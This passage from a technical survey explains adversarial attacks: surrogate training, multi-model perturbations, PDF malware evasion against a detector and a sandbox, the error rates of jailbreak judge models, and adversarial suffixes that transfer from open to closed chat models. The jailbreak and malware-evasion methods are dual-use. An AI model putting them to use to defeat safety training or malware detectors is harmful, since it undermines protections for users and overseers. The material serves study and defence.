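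A photograph of the target class can provide some of the same help as a surrogate. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid surrogates, which they count among the extra resources that some label-only attacks require. Instead, they move every pixel value in the original image by an equal amount towards its value in a photograph of the target class. On ImageNet, 10.1% of such directions reached the target class at some distance, compared with 0.5% when the photograph showed another class. Their attack generates many varied directions this way and tests each with a single query before it starts to shorten the distance.

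### A surrogate that improves during the attack

An attacker who has no model similar to the target can train a substitute, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues did. When queries are limited, the attacker has to decide when to stop training and start attacking. If the substitute is trained too little, few attacks transfer, but each query used for training leaves one fewer for attacks.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese (2021), in *AMEBA*, treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. The attacker has a large set of inputs and wants as many of them as possible to fool the target, which returns only labels. Each query goes to one of two actions:

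- Train: send the target a new input, add its label to the training set and retrain the surrogate. This counts as a success if the surrogate's accuracy on the target's labels rises, as measured by cross-validation (repeatedly testing on a part of the data held back from training).
- Attack: alter an input until it fools the surrogate and send it to the target. This counts as a success if the target misclassifies it.

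The attacker uses Thompson sampling to choose between attacking the target and training the surrogate. Each action has a count of successes S and a count of failures F, both starting at 1. Before each query, the attacker draws a random number for each action from the Beta(S, F) distribution, whose average is S/(S + F), and takes the action with the higher number. For example, after six successes in ten attacks and two in ten training queries, the averages are 7/12 and 3/12, so the attacker usually attacks but still trains occasionally, in case training has become more useful. Standard bandit theory assumes that each action's chance of success stays fixed, but here the chances change whenever the surrogate does. Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that the method works anyway.

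Most of the experiments used tabular data, a simple linear surrogate and a limit of 1,000 queries. The researchers compared AMEBA with 15 two-stage attacks that switched stages at different points. On a spam filter made of many decision trees, AMEBA evaded the filter with 395 messages, compared with 245 for the best two-stage attack. With a larger perturbation budget, the numbers were 560 and 462. On wine data, the advantage was as small as 241 to 230. Against four neural networks trained on handwritten digits, with 3,000 queries, AMEBA had 22% to 40% more successes than the best two-stage attack.

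The bandit accounts for only part of AMEBA's advantage. When a message can't yet fool the surrogate, AMEBA puts it back in the queue and tries it again after more training, while the two-stage attacks discard it. When Calzavara and colleagues repeated the spam experiment without these retries, AMEBA did worse than the best two-stage attack on both tree-based filters. Even so, the attacker didn't have to guess the best moment to switch stages, which is hard to predict.

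Retraining after every training query is practical for a linear model, and the slowest run took about ten minutes. Retraining a large image classifier would take much longer, and training a surrogate on the target's answers has also helped less with such models. Cai and colleagues found that these updates improved results only very slightly. They compared BASES with Simulator Attack, which uses several surrogates to train a general stand-in for unknown targets. In targeted attacks on a ResNeXt-101 classifier of small photographs, Simulator Attack succeeded 84.9% of the time with an average of 2,558 queries. BASES used 16 ready-made surrogates from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families and succeeded every time with an average of two queries.

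## Can one input fool several models at once?

When an attack must fool every model in a set, the highest accuracy among the attacked models matters more than the average. The car, for example, brakes if any of its three sign classifiers reports a stop sign. It will therefore brake every time for a picture that always fools two of the classifiers and never the third, even though the picture's average success rate is 67%.

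### The smallest game

Take two classifiers, A and B, and two perturbations within the budget, u and v, each of which fools only one classifier.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation u | Wrong | Right |
| Perturbation v | Right | Wrong |

The defender uses one classifier for each picture, and the attacker doesn't know which. An attacker who always uses u always fails against B, and one who always uses v always fails against A. An attacker who tosses a coin between u and v fools either classifier half the time. If the defender tosses a coin between A and B, no perturbation succeeds more than half the time. Neither side can do better than 50%, so the two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium.

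Choosing between perturbations by coin toss doesn't work against the car, because it runs both classifiers on the same picture. Whichever perturbation the attacker draws, one classifier still classifies the picture as a stop sign. Only a single perturbation that fools both classifiers would work.

The first-order account shows when such a perturbation exists. With the margin of 1 and gradient norm of 4 from the earlier example, a budget of 0.25 is enough to fool either classifier alone. If the two gradients have cosine c, the shortest perturbation that fools both has length

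0.25 · √( 2 / (1 + c) )

This length is 0.32 for c = 0.25, 0.35 for perpendicular gradients and 1.12 for c = −0.9. With a budget between 0.25 and this length, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both, which is the game in the table. With a larger budget, the attacker can fool both and so always wins.

### Playing against a larger set

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, extend the game to any finite set of classifiers. The defender picks a probability pᵢ for each classifier cᵢ, and the attacker picks a probability distribution q over perturbations v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε. The game is zero-sum, because the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. For a picture x with correct class y, the best attack is the q that maximises

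minᵢ P( cᵢ(x + v) ≠ y ), with v drawn from q

In other words, the attacker wants the highest possible success rate against the classifier that resists best.

The method needs a way to solve an easier problem, in which the attacker already knows the defender's probabilities and looks for the single perturbation that fools the largest share of them. Perdomo and Singer call this subroutine a best-response oracle. They use the word as theoretical computer scientists do, for a calculation that an algorithm can call on, so this oracle is not an outside source of answers. The attacker then runs the multiplicative-weights update:

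1. Give all n classifiers the same weight.
2. Find the best response v to the current weights and add it to a list.
3. Multiply the weight of every classifier that v fools by 1 − β, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat the last two steps T times, then attack with a random perturbation from the list.

In the smallest game with β = 0.5, both weights start at 1/2 and the two perturbations are equally good. If the attacker picks u, A's weight falls to 1/3 and B's rises to 2/3. The best response is now v, which brings both weights back to 1/2. If the attacker always picks u when the two are tied, the list alternates between u and v, and a random draw from it is the coin toss.

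With exact best responses, the attack on n classifiers comes within δ of the equilibrium after about 4 ln(n)/δ² rounds, or 644 rounds for five classifiers and δ = 0.1. Perdomo and Singer ran only 30 rounds in their experiments, for which their theorem guarantees a result within 0.46 of the equilibrium. This guarantee is so weak that the evidence for the method on real networks comes from experiments.

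### How hard is a best response?

For linear classifiers, the attacker can compute the best response exactly. With n classifiers and k classes, the possible combinations of answers divide the space of pictures into at most kⁿ regions, or 32 for five two-class models. Each region is convex, so quadratic programming, a standard optimisation method, can find its nearest point to the original picture. The attacker checks every region and keeps the reachable one where the misled classifiers have the most weight. For a fixed number of classifiers, the calculation takes polynomial time in the number of pixels.

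The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of classifiers, and 40 two-class models could produce about a trillion. Perdomo and Singer prove a hardness result for this case. In their construction, each classifier uses a different pixel, so the attacker can fool any subset of them. Some perturbation then gives the defender an error rate of exactly B if and only if some of the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ add up to B. Deciding whether they do is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

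The proof shows that reaching an exact error rate is hard, but the attacker needs the highest error rate. In its construction, the highest rate is easy to reach, because raising every pixel slightly fools all the classifiers. The conclusion is still correct, since finding a point that satisfies as many of a set of linear inequalities as possible is also a well-known NP-hard problem.

The problem is hard when no perturbation within the budget fools every model. If the models are linear two-class classifiers and such a perturbation exists, gradient descent on a weighted sum of their losses gets as close to it as desired. Each loss must fall to zero once its model gives a wrong answer, so that the model no longer affects the gradient. Attacking the average of the classifiers lacks this property. If three classifiers have margins of −5, 1 and 1, their average has a margin of −1 and is wrong,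 although two of the three are still right.

### Five networks and 100 photographs

For neural networks, the regions are no longer convex, so Perdomo and Singer approximated the best response with 40 steps of gradient descent. They downloaded five ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets, two VGG networks and a DenseNet) and chose 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They gave the attacker white-box access to every network, arguing that many developers use public pre-trained models. The ℓ2 budget was 0.8 for pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical change of about 0.2% of the range per pixel value.

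| Attack | Mean accuracy of the five networks | Accuracy of the best surviving network |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single network | 70.2% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged ensemble | 26.2% | 55% |
| One best response to equal weights | 16.2% | 36% |
| Full method | 15.1% | 24.2% |

The right-hand column shows the highest accuracy among the five networks on each photograph, averaged over the photographs. The single best response therefore left at least one network correct on 36 photographs and fooled all five on the other 64. This is the relevant result for the braking car. The full method's 24.2% applies to a defender who uses one network at a time, so it doesn't mean that any single picture fooled all five networks 75.8% of the time.

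Between the last two rows, the mean falls by only one percentage point while the best surviving accuracy falls by about 12 points, so nearly all the benefit of randomising comes from the networks that resisted best. The lead over the averaged ensemble is less certain because the ensemble attack used the momentum method with about five steps, compared with 40 for the best response, and the longer search may explain some of the difference.

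A test on handwritten digits shows the trade-off more clearly, because the best responses were exact. Perdomo and Singer trained five linear classifiers, each on a random quarter of the pixels. Randomising the attack lowered the highest accuracy among the five from 30% to 16.8% but raised the mean from 12% to 13.4%, so the attacker gave up a little average success to do better against the hardest model. A single best response needed a 20% larger budget to reach 16.8%, and an attack on the averaged ensemble needed a 62% larger one. Attacks on one classifier never brought the highest accuracy below 99%, even with a budget 30 times as large.

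### Forcing a single picture past every model

An attacker who must fool several models with one image can give more weight to the most resistant ones while building it. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) tests this on four known MNIST classifiers. With equal weights, the attack usually fooled two of them but often failed on the others, and it fooled all four at once only 48.17% of the time. When the weights shifted towards whichever model had the highest remaining loss, it fooled all four 90.16% of the time. A defender testing a set of models can also use the final weights to see which is hardest to fool.

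A more demanding attacker may want each model to make a different mistake. In *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2020) imagine an attacker working for a manufacturer that wants only its competitors' products to fail, and another who wants to cause chaos. Using an attack that was also white-box, they altered a photograph of a Gila monster so that six ImageNet networks each gave it a different wrong label: bison, balloon, pole, acorn, washbasin and custard apple.

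Their algorithm approximates each network's decision boundary by a plane at every step. Each plane contributes one linear condition on the perturbation, so six networks impose six conditions on 150,528 pixel values. Unless the conditions contradict each other, many perturbations satisfy them all, and the only question is how large the smallest one is. If m models are equally far from their chosen labels and every pair of directions has cosine c, the smallest joint perturbation is

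√( m / (1 + (m − 1)c) )

times as long as the perturbation for one model. For six unrelated directions, this factor is only about 2.4. The formula explains why the result is less surprising than it looks, though it holds only where the planes are good approximations.

Megyeri and colleagues attacked sets of three and six networks, using 52 to 74 photographs that every network in the set classified correctly. Some attacks required randomly chosen labels, and others required labels that the networks considered especially unlikely. Every attempt succeeded, changing each pixel value by less than 1% of its range on average. The attacks had no fixed budget, and the search stopped only when it succeeded or reached a high limit on the number of steps, so this success rate isn't comparable with the others in this section.

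The number of steps varied much more than the success rate. An untargeted attack on one network took between 6.5 and 9.2 steps on average. Making all six agree on the same wrong label took between 25 and 58, depending on how the algorithm chose its steps, and the hardest label patterns took orders of magnitude more. Three networks with different architectures needed somewhat larger perturbations than three DenseNets. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought similar networks would be harder to push towards unrelated labels.

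### Without access to the models

With score oracles, the attacker can estimate the gradients these methods require. The number of queries grows with the number of targets. If one gradient estimate takes 50 queries, an attack on five models needs 250 queries per step.

*Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) develops such an attack, ZO-Min-Max, which uses only the values of each model's loss. It looks for one perturbation that works on several classes of picture as well as several models, and gives every model-class pair a weight. A parameter λ controls the balance between the average and the worst case. With N pairs and current losses f₁, …, f_N, the weights are the non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that lie closest to

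1/N + fᵢ/(2λ)

For two pairs with losses of 1 and 0.6, λ = 1 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, while λ = 0.1 puts all the weight on the harder pair. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time on each pair, and did much better on the most resistant pair than an attack that minimised the average loss.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Multiple Black-boxes Attack via Adversarial Example Generation Network*, describe their work on the MBbA method as the first study of attacks on several black-box models, although ZO-Min-Max came two years earlier. Their example is a bank door that opens only after separate checks of a person's face, voice and fingerprint. MBbA trains a generator that takes a photograph and the desired wrong labels. All the targets share part of the generator, and each has its own decoder, which produces the altered picture.

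The attack targeted classifiers that choose between two labels for a face photograph, such as glasses or no glasses. Against three models that all predicted gender, it succeeded on 93.2%, 90.1% and 75.8% of photographs, and it fooled all three at once on 70.3%. Against six models that each predicted a different attribute, the individual success rates ranged from 67.2% to 90.7%, and the joint rate was 60.2%. If failures had been independent across models, the joint rates would have been about 64% and 25%, respectively. The attack therefore tended to fail on the same photographs across models, and the most resistant model largely determined the joint rate.

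These results are weak evidence that one input can fool several models. Every target has its own decoder, so each model apparently receives a different altered version of the photograph. That would work against a door with separate sensors, but not against a car whose classifiers share a camera. Duan and colleagues report a training time of 45.7 hours for the six models, compared with at least 190 hours for methods that train a separate attack for each, but they give no query counts. They also don't explain how the generator obtains a gradient through a model that it can only query.

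### One text, several tasks

The same problem can arise when a single language model performs several tasks on one text. In *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the emotion in a sentence and to translate it into French and Chinese. Their attack, CEMA, alters the sentence so that both the emotion label and the translations get worse.

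CEMA reduces all the tasks to one classification problem, based on the idea that some underlying property of an input affects every answer. In the researchers' example, a system decides whether an animal is a mammal, whether it can fly and how many legs it has. Making the system see a bird instead of a cat would change all three answers. For text, the attacker sends 100 sentences to the target and sorts them into two groups based on the sentences and the target's outputs. The attacker then trains a substitute model to predict a sentence's group, applies several existing text attacks to this substitute, keeps the altered sentences that remain similar to the original, and picks the one that fools the most additional substitutes.

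The 100 queries cover a whole dataset. Earlier single-task attacks in the comparison could use up to 55 queries per sentence and often needed tens of thousands in total. CEMA needs fewer because it never tests a finished sentence on the target. This makes it a transfer attack with a small amount of training on the target's answers.

In classification tasks, CEMA succeeded against ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024, between 32% and 39% of the time. Deleting the last letter from 40% of the words succeeded between 14% and 18% of the time. CEMA also lowered the translations' BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with a reference translation, to between 0.25 and 0.39, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for deleting letters. Against smaller specialised classifiers, it succeeded about 60% to 81% of the time.

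Wang and colleagues report each task separately, so these figures don't measure how often one sentence caused errors on every task. The measures also favor the attacker. One sample alteration turns "I love you" into "I like you", which arguably changes the correct answer when "love" is one of the available emotions. Even a perfect translation of the altered sentence would differ from the reference and get a lower BLEU score. With only 10 queries, CEMA still succeeded more than 30% of the time on classification. A substitute model can learn little from ten sentences, so much of the success probably comes from the target models' general sensitivity to misspelled and replaced words. Using a language model to correct the text before it reached the target weakened the attack but didn't stop it, and neither did adversarial training.

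### Choosing a model at random

In the smallest game, a defender who always uses the same classifier loses every time to an attacker who knows which one it is. Choosing a classifier at random raises the defender's accuracy to 50%. It also requires running only one model for each picture, whereas an ensemble of four or five takes four or five times the computation. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits Pinot and colleagues with the theoretical argument that, for any fixed classifier, some randomised one is more robust to attacks that don't randomise.

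Pinot and colleagues also reported large gains in experiments, but *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* attributes them to a weak test. Standard projected gradient descent failed on the random ensembles, while an attack designed for them succeeded. The smallest game suggests how the standard attack can fail. If A and B have equal margins and exactly opposite gradients, the gradient of their average loss is zero. An attack that follows this gradient never moves the input, so the measured accuracy stays at 100%, although moving the input in either direction would fool one of the classifiers and halve the accuracy.

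*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) is more favourable to random choice. It derives conditions under which random choice helps and gives methods for finding the best probabilities and training suitable models. But random choice can't help when one perturbation fools every member, and it protects less if the attacker can try again. In the smallest game, if the defender tosses a new coin for each query, an attacker who submits the same picture three times has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

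### Training models to share fewer weaknesses

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, try to make joint perturbations harder to find. They train a set of models together and give each customer or device one at random, so an attacker who obtains one copy should learn little about the others. The training rewards accuracy and penalises both similar gradients and any increase in one model's loss when the input moves along another model's gradient.

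When only similar gradients were penalised, three models kept just 21% accuracy on adversarial images made on one another. Penalising only transfer raised this to 85.9%, and using both penalties raised it to 96.2%. The first-order account fails here because a step perpendicular to a model's gradient can still increase that model's loss if the loss curves enough.

The main test used four models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. When the attacker had only one model, the others kept between 89% and 96% accuracy. When the attacker had two or three, the remaining models kept at least 90%. Attacking all four together reduced the accuracy of each to about 0%. Nearly every photograph therefore has a single perturbation that fools all four models, and the defence only stops attackers from finding it when they lack some of the models.

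Abdelnabi and Fritz compared their defense with adversarial training by averaging accuracy over every combination of the model the attacker held and the model they attacked. Against a 20-step attack, three of their models averaged 63.9% and eight averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.5% for three adversarially trained models. Their models were also more accurate on unaltered pictures, at about 94% compared with 85%. But the average depends heavily on how often the attacker holds the same model they attack. When they do, the accuracy of Abdelnabi and Fritz's models falls to zero, while an adversarially trained model still classifies about half of the pictures correctly.

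All the attackers in this study prepare their pictures on models they have. Making the models different wouldn't stop an attacker from querying an unfamiliar copy directly, as in the score and label attacks described earlier, because those attacks don't rely on transfer from another model.

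## What if two oracles answer different questions about the same input?

An attacker who alters a picture only needs to check whether the target gave the wrong answer, because the perturbation budget keeps the picture recognizable. A stop sign whose pixel values have changed by 3%, for example, still looks like a stop sign. In files and text, however, one altered byte can stop a program from running, and one altered word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The attacker therefore needs a second oracle to check whether the program still works or the sentence still has the intended meaning.

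*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) contrasts pictures with program files, where the attacker must choose from a discrete set of changes that preserve the file's behaviour. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) defines this requirement using a suite of automated tests to represent the behaviour that must be preserved. It also requires plausibility, meaning that a person who inspects the altered object must believe it is genuine.

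A weak second oracle makes an attack look more successful than it is. *DroidBreaker* (2026), which concerns Android malware, reports that many earlier attacks broke the apps they altered, and that incomplete tests of whether the apps still worked led to overestimated success rates. It may also be impossible to satisfy both oracles. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector may correctly classify every working variant of a malicious program, in which case no search can succeed.

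### Turning two yes-or-no answers into a score

Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, studied an attacker who wants to email a malicious PDF file past a provider's filter and knows nothing about how the filter works. The attacker has three black boxes:

- The detector accepts or rejects a file. The attacker can probe it by sending emails to their own account, but only a limited number of times before the provider blocks them.
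- The tester reports whether a file still does its harmful work. In the experiments this was a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that opens the file and records what happens. Each test took about 45 seconds.
- The morpher makes one random change to a file. The attacker can't predict its effect but can repeat it exactly.

The attacker wants a file that the detector accepts and the tester still finds harmful. At the start, every candidate is harmful and rejected, so the two answers give no reason to prefer one candidate to another. Dang and colleagues solve this by measuring how far each answer is from flipping. They apply a long series of random changes to a file and count

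- m, the number of changes after which the tester first reports the file as harmless;
- r, the number of changes after which the detector first accepts it.

If r is smaller than m, the detector accepted the file while the file still worked, so the attack succeeded. Otherwise, the attacker scores the series as m − r, and a score closer to zero is better.

Suppose the attacker tries two series of changes, P and Q, on the same file. On P, the file stops working at change 12 and the detector first accepts it at change 20, for a score of −8. On Q, the file stops working at change 15 and the detector first accepts it at change 18, for a score of −3. Both failed, but Q came closer. The attacker goes back to a point on Q where the file still worked, say change 11, and starts a new random series from there. This time the detector accepts the file after 7 more changes, and the file stops working after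 9. The score is +2, and the detector accepts the files after 7 and 8 changes while they are still harmful.

Instead of testing every file on a path, the attacker can use bisection, as label-only attacks on images also do. It finds each flip in a series of 64 changes with about six queries. This assumes that a broken file won't start working again and that the detector won't go back to rejecting a file it has accepted. An exception makes the count unreliable for that path but doesn't affect the others.

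The score is useful only if progress is gradual. Dang and colleagues model a file as having hidden amounts of harmful function and suspicious appearance, which random changes reduce at varying rates. The file usually loses its harmful function before the detector accepts it. In one case, the function lasted about 42 changes, while the detector Hidost kept rejecting the file for about 60. With the rates and spreads they estimated, and if the two rates vary independently, a single random series of changes has very roughly a one in 2,000 chance of success. The guided search improves these odds by continuing from the best series so far. But if a single change could completely remove either the function or the suspicious appearance, all the files that still worked would have the same chance of success, and the score would be noise.

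### Results on 500 malicious files

Dang and colleagues tested the method on 500 malicious PDF files and two research detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, which they modified to return only a decision. For each detector, the guided search found a working variant of every file that evaded detection. A purely random search did too, so the 100% success rate mostly reflects how weak the detectors were. The score made the search faster. Against PDFrate, most files took at most 494 detector queries, compared with about 1,500 for a random search that also used bisection. Against Hidost, the average attack took 5 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for random search with bisection and 6.7 hours for random search without bisection.

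Those 5 minutes required nine machines, each running 24 sandboxes at once. An attack on Hidost used up to 2,073 tester queries, which would take a single sandbox about a day. The defender doesn't see this testing, but every detector query risks discovery, so Dang and colleagues designed the search to limit detector queries. They note that an attacker who has more reason to limit tester queries can swap the roles of the two oracles.

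In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) had already attacked PDF malware detectors using the numerical scores the detectors assign to files. They suggested that hiding these scores would stop their attack. To compare the methods, Dang and colleagues made both detectors stricter and allowed 2,500 detector queries per file.

| Search method | Detector's answer | Success on strictest PDFrate | Success on strictest Hidost |
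|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with bisection | Accept or reject | 5% | 8% |
| Xu, Qi and Evans | Numerical score | 26% | 50% |
| Dang and colleagues | Accept or reject | 35% | 62% |

The attacker with less information from the detector did better. Dang and colleagues suspect this is because their score combines both oracles, while the earlier method relies mainly on the detector. A detector's score shows how suspicious a file looks, but not whether the file is about to stop working.

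Hiding scores is therefore a poor defence, but the comparison doesn't show that yes-or-no answers are more informative than scores, since an attacker who sees scores could run the same search. More likely, the earlier attack made too little use of its tester. Dang and colleagues also switched off that attack's feature for reusing successful changes on other files, because their own method had nothing similar.

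### When the second oracle is a judge model

With language models, the property that matters is usually a property of the output. An attacker who asks a safeguarded model for forbidden material can see whether it refused, but a reply that isn't a refusal may still be vague, wrong or off the subject. Early studies often counted a reply as a success if it didn't open with a stock refusal phrase, as Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Researchers now mostly use a judge model, which reads the request and the reply and decides whether the attack succeeded. Because the judge only reads the text, it can't establish whether a set of instructions would work, whereas a sandbox runs a file and observes what it does.

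Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from an "oracle" criterion, by which they mean the correct verdict under a precise definition of success. Researchers usually can't consult this ideal standard and have to rely on the judge instead. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average,

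reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose an attack truly succeeds 5% of the time, and the judge recognises every success but also accepts 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 replies, the judge accepts all 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. The reported rate is 14.5%, and only about a third of the reported successes are real. The same judge does much less damage when attacks succeed often:

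| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 9% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 28% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 91% |

The judge is therefore least reliable for well-defended models, and it understates improvements in them. If a new safeguard cuts the true attack success rate from 5% to 1%, a fall of four-fifths, the reported rate falls by only a quarter.

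Judges also miss real successes, which lowers the reported rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two errors cancel when the true success rate equals FPR divided by the sum of FPR and the share of successes missed. For a judge that accepts 30% of failures and misses 10% of successes, that rate is 75%. The judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it.

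### Searching for replies that the judge accepts

Many attacks try each request repeatedly and count a success as soon as the judge accepts any reply. Suppose the model always fulfils 5% of requests and never the rest, and the judge again accepts 10% of failures. If the judge's errors are independent, ten attempts at a request the model never fulfils have a 65% chance of producing at least one false success. The reported rate rises from 14.5% with one attempt to 67% with ten, while the true rate stays at 5%, so only about one reported success in 13 is real. Actual judges tend to give similar replies the same verdict, which slows this growth. Repeated attempts also produce real successes when a model complies only some of the time.

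An attack that uses the judge's verdicts to improve its next attempt can steer its search towards replies that the judge, which is also a model, wrongly marks as successful. The judge's errors are then not just random, and its false-positive rate on ordinary replies is no longer a good guide to its error rate on the replies the attack finds.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) looked for these effects in five attack methods and four open models. One method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly varied attempts per request and has a judge pick the most harmful-looking reply. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. They also found that human raters did not judge replies to be more harmful as the attacks continued optimising.

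One possible remedy is to select replies with one judge and score them with another. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowered the reported rate only modestly compared with using a single judge for both. But they had trained the two judges in the same way, so the judges may have shared many errors. A panel of judges has the same weakness. For several kinds of request, Schwinn and colleagues found judges that agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

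### How often judges are wrong

Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did only slightly better than a coin toss. The selection left out the plain refusals that judges classify easily, so this result doesn't show that judges are useless in general. The first judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that were really harmful) is unclear because the paper gives both 22% and 78%.

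Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 human-labelled replies from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, without this filter. The judges were HarmBench's own classifier and three small chat models with instructions to grade replies. Their published precision and recall (the share of real successes accepted) imply that about 45% of the replies were real successes. They also imply what rate each judge would have reported:

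| Judge | Precision | Recall | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The reported rates differ widely, even though all four judges graded the same replies. The chat models were small and already old, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so these figures are weak evidence of how the best available judges would perform.

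In Mu's comparison of six evaluators, the most accurate was JADES, which breaks a request into weighted parts and scores the reply on each. It wrongly accepted 5.8% of failures in one dataset and 3.9% in another. The second dataset was harder because it contained no refusals, only replies that engaged with the request to some degree, and 73 of its 330 replies were successes. On that dataset, the JailbreakBench evaluator, which gives a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. If only 5% of replies were successes, a judge with a 3.9% false-positive rate would have roughly 43% false reports among its reported successes, even if it caught every real one.

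### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, Lee and colleagues recommend solving the earlier formula for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the first example this gives (0.145 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), which is the correct 5%. The answer is very sensitive to the estimated false-positive rate when successes are rare. An estimate of 8% instead of 10% would give a true rate of 7.1%, and 12% would give 2.8%. To estimate the false-positive rate to within two percentage points, researchers would need human labels for nearly 900 failed attacks.

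Gao proposes a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This fails if the precision was measured on data with a different success rate. The judge in the example has a precision of 91% when half of the attacks succeed, and multiplying 14.5% by 0.91 gives 13.2%, still far above the true 5%.

A judge's error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, but it makes different kinds of error on the two systems, so its estimated success rates are 46% and 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to justify any correction that uses the same human-labelled sample for several models.

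## Do attacks built on open language models work on closed ones?

The developer of an open language model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it and use it as a surrogate. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and outsiders can only query it. Developers train both kinds to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway.

### What changes when the input is text

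An attacker can change a pixel value by 3% of its range, but can't change text in such small steps, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The attacker can still use an open model's gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement for a token would change the loss. But replacing a token is a large change, so this first-order estimate may be badly wrong. The attacker therefore uses the gradient only to choose candidate replacements, and has to run the open model on them to see which ones help.

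The limit on the attack is different too. In the best-known text attacks, the attacker adds a short string, called a suffix, to the end of an unchanged request. The suffix can be obvious nonsense because it doesn't have to pass for ordinary writing, so the limit is its length rather than a perturbation budget.

A person or a judge model has to assess the language model's open-ended reply to decide whether an attack succeeded, so the attacker needs a simpler number to minimise during the search.

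### One suffix for several models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the ensemble idea to text. Let r be a harmful request, s the suffix and a the opening words of a reply that complies. The loss on model m is

L(m, r, s) = −log P(a | r, s)

where P is the probability that model m gives to the whole opening. The researchers looked for the one suffix that minimises the sum of this loss over 25 requests and two or four open models. Summing over requests favours a suffix that also works on new ones, and summing over models favours one that transfers. The loss covers only the opening because a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

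Surrogate image classifiers can all take the same pixels, but language models may divide text into tokens in different ways, and then the attacker can't simply add up their gradients. This restricts which models can go into an ensemble, although the finished suffix can still work on a model that divides text differently.

Zou and colleagues used two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, to make two suffixes, and used Vicuna and two sizes of another model, Guanaco, to make a third. They joined the three to make a fourth. The table shows how often five closed models of the time complied with 388 new requests.

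| Closed model | No suffix | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of the four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, which contains the figures that made the attack famous, a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. Elsewhere, the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. For PaLM-2, the researchers also drew eight replies per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any of them complied. None of the three short suffixes on its own succeeded against a closed model more than half the time.

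In the last column, the rate for GPT-3.5 is about 40 times the rate for Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack worked best on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, Vicuna was a substitute like the ones Papernot, Jha and colleagues describe, except that other people had already sent the queries and trained the model. This can't be the whole explanation, since PaLM-2 was easier to fool than GPT-4 in two of the three columns with a suffix.

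Adding Guanaco to the ensemble raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but slightly lowered it on GPT-4. Each figure comes from only one or two suffixes, so some of this may be chance. Longer optimisation didn't always help. In one run, transfer to the closed models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogates didn't go back up. Dong and colleagues had seen the same kind of overfitting in adversarial images made with many small steps.

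### Later tests found that transfer was unreliable

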